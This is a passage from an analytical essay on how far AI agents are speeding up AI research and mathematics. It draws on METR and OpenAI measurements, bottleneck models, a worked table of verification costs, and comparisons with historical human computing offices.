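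A doubling fits the bottleneck models quite well. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. At θ = −1, that would require about 25 percent of the research to have become free. In Clancy's model it would require 44 percent. So METR's result does not show that bottlenecks are weak, but it does show a field speeding up noticeably as machines take over its work, which Clancy could not find in the history of automation. The speedup is also larger than the 5 to 18 percent that Langley would likely have gained from free calculation.

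The two sides disagree most about what happens next, and outsiders can check very little of this. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the material removed. He still thinks a simple extrapolation puts AI that improves itself without people less than a year away.

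Counts of code are a weaker guide. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) concludes that coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher can get done, but that the gain is less than 8-fold because coding is only part of the job. Some of his colleagues reject this view. His conclusion assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Even researchers who get twice as much done may have to wait for computers to run their experiments, so the company's progress could rise by less.

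### Which tasks AI agents finish

OpenAI has measured which of its research tasks AI agents can do alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents finished an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

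A success rate of 46 percent saves less than 46 percent of a researcher's time, because someone has to check which results are good. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's work takes half an hour, and the person starts over whenever the agent has failed. The average time per task would then be as follows.

| Agent's success rate | Average human time per task | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
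| 23% | 2.8 hours | 1.07 |
| 25% | 2.75 hours | 1.09 |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 |

Doubling the success rate from 23 to 46 percent raises the time saved from about 11 minutes to 53. This is one reason AI can seem nearly useless for research and then, within half a year, quite useful. At high success rates, checking limits the speedup. Even an agent that never failed would make this work only six times as fast if people kept checking everything. The planners of the Mathematical Tables Project solved a similar problem with a check by differences, which was much quicker than repeating the work. Researchers have no check that simple for most of what AI agents produce.

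OpenAI does not expect its research as a whole to speed up as much as these measures. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warned that AI research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system.

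That division of labor resembles the one in a computing office, where planners set the problem and human computers worked it out. But the boundary between the two roles is moving much faster now. Human computers worked beside electronic ones at Langley for at least twenty years, whereas OpenAI's figure for longer tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent in seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities AI needs for such research are getting harder to measure.

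### Mathematics

Pure mathematics is the best test of what happens when AI can do most of a field's work, because mathematicians need hardly any equipment and do not have to wait for experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mathematicians solve two famous problems a year, rising to 32 once AI systems work on them too.

That would be 16 times the earlier rate. As far as the evidence shows, no field as a whole sped up that much when electronic computers arrived. But Benjamin Jones's model allows a jump of this size in a field that needs little besides thinking. At θ = −1, making three quarters of the work free would be enough. The rate could not last on any fixed list of famous problems, and such problems are not a random sample of mathematics. A lasting jump across the whole field would be strong evidence against the idea that AI can only speed up research a little.

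Whether mathematics would then have sped up 16-fold depends on its goal. If the goal is understanding, solved problems are only a proxy, and their number could rise much faster than mathematicians' understanding.

Charles Coulson raised a version of this objection when he complained about accurate numbers in quantum chemistry. He was partly right, because chemists got better numbers for years before the calculations changed how they thought.

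Benjamin Jones's model requires its user to define progress before estimating its speed. If progress in mathematics means solved problems, an AI system that can solve them removes most of the bottleneck. If it means what mathematicians understand, they still have to read the proofs, work out why the results are true and teach them to others. AI may help by explaining a proof or finding a simpler one, but producing proofs faster does not raise the limit on how much mathematics a person can learn in a year.
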